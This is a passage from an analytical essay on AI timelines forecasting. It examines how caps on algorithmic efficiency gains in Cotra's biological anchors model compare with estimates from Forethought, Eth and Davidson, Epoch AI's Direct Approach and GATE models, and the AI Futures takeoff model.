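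The brain exists whichever anchor is right, so the same floor applies to all of them. It gives caps from 4 OOM for the lifetime anchor to 17 OOM for the evolution anchor. Reaching the 17 OOM cap would mean that researchers no longer needed to repeat evolution because they had learned what it found. This could happen suddenly. On his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky mentions a possible breakthrough, perhaps inspired by neuroscience, that would let AI do almost everything a brain can without massive trial and error. He says that Cotra's model essentially leaves out such possibilities.

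The main weakness of this method is that it gives no date. It also depends on the figure for the brain, and an error of 1 OOM in that figure moves every cap by 1 OOM.

### Estimates of physical limits

Humans are probably the first animals intelligent enough to do science, and there is no reason to think they are the most efficient learners possible. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, tries to estimate how much better software could become. Forethought describes it as a rough note and has less confidence than usual in its methods and conclusions.

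The first of the estimate's two parts is the gap in training compute between AI and the human brain. Forethought assumed that GPT-6, then a future model, would take 1e29 FLOP to train, which is 5 orders of magnitude more than a human lifetime of learning. This comparison assumes that a FLOP is roughly as useful in GPT-6 as in a brain.

The second part is the gap between the brain and the limit, which Forethought puts at another 4 to 10 OOM. Some of this could come from better data, since people spend little of their lives on focused study and a brain gets very little training for its size. The rest could come from better algorithms. Evolution searched blindly, brains have to satisfy biological constraints, and the large differences between people suggest that a typical brain is well short of the best possible. The two parts total 9 to 15 OOM, with a midpoint of about 12.

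The range of 4 to 10 OOM comes from *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by Davidson and Tom Houlden. In the discussion of that work, one of them said they had asked various people how efficiency could improve beyond the level of the brain and how large they guessed the gains would be, then had others review the answers. He called the estimates "especially speculative" and agreed that a much wider range would be fair.

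These figures can be compared with Cotra's caps by converting them into a floor. A limit 4 to 10 OOM below the brain's 1e24 FLOP is between 1e14 and 1e20 FLOP, which gives the lifetime anchor a cap of 8 to 14 OOM. The other anchors would have higher caps. At Cotra's halving times, algorithms would not reach these caps by 2100 under any anchor, so adopting these limits would have the same effect as removing the caps. If efficiency instead improved 3x a year, the lifetime requirement would reach its floor between about 2042 and 2054.

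A floor of 1e14 FLOP is hard to believe, because a brain performs that much computation in a tenth of a second. Even 1e20 FLOP is only about 28 hours of brain activity. But Forethought was estimating the gain in effective compute, which is how much more developers could achieve with the same hardware. On the central estimate, a run of 1e29 FLOP with the best possible software would achieve as much as 1e41 FLOP with GPT-6's software. Someone could match GPT-6 with 1e17 FLOP only if the gain were equally large in tiny training runs. A cap limits how far the computation needed for one fixed goal can fall, so 12 OOM is probably too high for a cap even if Forethought is right.

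The same note also derives a limit from physics. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, so one joule can erase at most about 3e20 bits. Forethought assumed about ten erasures per FLOP, which gives at most 3e19 FLOP per joule. Current chips perform about 1e13 FLOP per joule, which leaves room for 6.5 OOM of improvement, although computers that avoid erasing information could in theory exceed this limit.

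There is no known comparable law for how much computation learning requires. A training run presumably has to set each parameter at least once, which would take about 3e14 operations for a model of the size Cotra assumed. That is 13.5 OOM below the lifetime anchor, much too low to help in choosing between caps of 2 and 5 OOM.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, give two reasons why software progress must have a limit. Signals take time to travel through hardware, which restricts how fast improvements can happen, and a fixed stock of hardware can run only a finite number of different algorithms. They put no number on the limit and stress how uncertain it is. They add that progress could slow well before reaching it.

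Their main quantity suggests another way to calculate a cap. They define r as the number of times software doubles when the cumulative amount of research doubles. If r stays constant, then

total gain in OOM = r × log10(growth in cumulative research).

With r = 1, a cap of 2 OOM means that cumulative research grows 100-fold by 2100, and a cap of 5 OOM means that it grows 100,000-fold. Suppose that cumulative research doubles every five years from 2025. It would double 15 times by 2100, so algorithmic efficiency would grow by 4.5 OOM with r = 1, 3.2 with r = 0.7 and 6.8 with r = 1.5. A limit set this way depends on research effort, not on the training requirement.

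It also becomes much less restrictive if AI takes over the research. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which software doubles in the first month after that happens. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, and software still improves about 30-fold within a year. With r above 1, the doublings get shorter until r falls. They think r is probably above 1, based on the historical record. If AI can automate research before it can transform the economy, a cap based on the growth of the human workforce would be far too low.

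This method depends heavily on r staying the same. But measurements of r come from the first few orders of magnitude of progress, and a cap is needed because later gains may be harder to find.

### Using a range of caps

None of these methods gives a precise number, so a probability distribution seems to reflect the uncertainty better than a single cap. Hobbhahn similarly objected that the halving times for computation and algorithms were fixed values, and thought they should ideally be distributions that change over time. He tried to allow for the missing uncertainty in his personal forecast, which also takes account of events such as wars and pandemics. That forecast is more spread out than his adapted model and has a median of about 2041 instead of 2036.

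He did not mention the caps, but the same approach works for them. Suppose a cap is equally likely to be any whole number from 2 to 8 OOM, and algorithms improve 3x a year. The other inputs are the same as in the earlier calculation of when each median becomes affordable.

| Cap (OOM) | Medium-horizon | Long-horizon | Evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2045 | 2073 | after 2100 |
| 3 | 2041 | 2063 | after 2100 |
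| 4 | 2037 | 2055 | after 2100 |
| 5 | 2035 | 2048 | 2073 |
| 6 | 2035 | 2043 | 2063 |
| 7 | 2035 | 2040 | 2055 |
| 8 | 2035 | 2040 | 2048 |

With this range, there is a four in seven chance that a project can afford the evolution median by 2100, and a five in seven chance that one can afford the medium-horizon median by 2040. Under Cotra's cap of 3 OOM, the medium-horizon median would become affordable just after 2040.

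The seven long-horizon dates average about 2052, but running the model with the average cap of 5 OOM gives 2048. The two results differ because a low cap can delay the date by decades, while a cap higher than necessary has no effect. A forecaster should therefore run the model once for each cap and average the resulting probabilities, instead of running it once with the average cap.

The combined forecast does not depend on whether high caps for different anchors occur together, because the model adds up the anchors' probabilities. But if high caps tend to occur with short halving times, early dates become more likely than they would be if the cap and the halving time were independent.

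The range still needs a justification, especially at the lower end, because those caps affect the average long-horizon date most. Leaving out caps of 2 and 3 OOM would make that date more than six years earlier, at about 2045, while leaving out caps of 7 and 8 OOM would make it almost five years later.

### Limits in later forecasting models

Epoch AI's Direct Approach model already uses a distribution for the limit on algorithmic progress. It estimates how much computation it would take to train an AI whose scientific writing a human judge could not reliably tell from an expert's. The limit is a separate input, measured from 2023. The natural logarithm of the limit in OOM is normally distributed, with a mean of 1.65 and a standard deviation of 0.656, so the median limit is about 5.2 OOM and the 80% range is about 2.2 to 12 OOM.

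These numbers come from a poll of Epoch AI's own researchers. They are only informed opinion, but they draw on more than one person's judgment and show how much the limit might vary. At the simulation's central rate of about 0.37 OOM a year, progress from 2020 to 2023 comes to roughly 1 OOM, and adding this makes the distribution comparable with Cotra's caps. There is then a less than 1% chance that the limit is as low as her lifetime cap, and about a one-in-three chance that it is as low as her evolution cap.

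In this model, too, progress slows down gradually. If v is the efficiency factor that uninterrupted progress would give, and l is the limit written as a factor, the actual factor is

l × (1 − exp(−v/l)).

When v reaches l, algorithms have achieved 63% of the maximum factor, so they are only 0.2 OOM short of it.

At the central rate, uninterrupted progress would reach the median limit in about 2036, seven years after the model's median date for TAI. The limit therefore matters mainly when the requirement is high. The overall probability of TAI rises from 57% by 2030 to 85% by 2050, but only to 91% by 2100. Limits on spending and hardware also contribute to this slowdown.

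Each run of the simulation draws the limit independently of the training requirement, so a run that needs 1e35 FLOP is no more likely to have a high limit than one that needs 1e28. In Cotra's approach, by contrast, the cap rises with the requirement. Anyone who accepts her argument could correlate the two draws, so that high requirements tend to come with high limits, but would have to choose how strongly to correlate them.

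*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of automation, also limits total gains in hardware and software, with growth slowing as each approaches its theoretical maximum. It separately accounts for one source of apparent algorithmic progress: developers can make up for a smaller training run by letting the finished model compute for longer on each task. Every 1 to 2 OOM of extra computation during use can replace about 1 OOM of training computation. In one example, a model trained with 1e30 FLOP gets 100 times as much computation on difficult tasks and performs as if it had been trained with 1e31 FLOP.

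This exchange can usually yield a few orders of magnitude at most. Cotra's spreadsheet has no separate entry for it, so a forecaster who counts it as algorithmic progress should raise the cap by only a small amount and account for the trained model taking more compute to run.

According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Davidson's Full Takeoff Model calculates software progress with a semi-endogenous growth model, a type of economic model in which each improvement takes more research than the last. This links software progress to the training requirement without separate caps. If TAI takes more computation, it arrives later, so researchers have longer to improve the algorithms.

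*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates how much effective compute it would take to automate an AI company's coding. It bases this estimate on extrapolating METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, rather than on the brain. The model then covers the automation of research itself. Progress levels off at the limits of intelligence only at the end of the last stage, after AI has replaced human researchers.

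That is a limit on how capable AI can become, not on how little compute someone could use to train a system of a given capability. Progress can also fizzle out earlier if new ideas become harder to find faster than AI gets better at choosing research directions. In most of the group's simulations, more than half of the progress towards general AI comes from software, so a cap of 2 OOM like the one Cotra gave the lifetime anchor could change this forecast far more than it changed hers.
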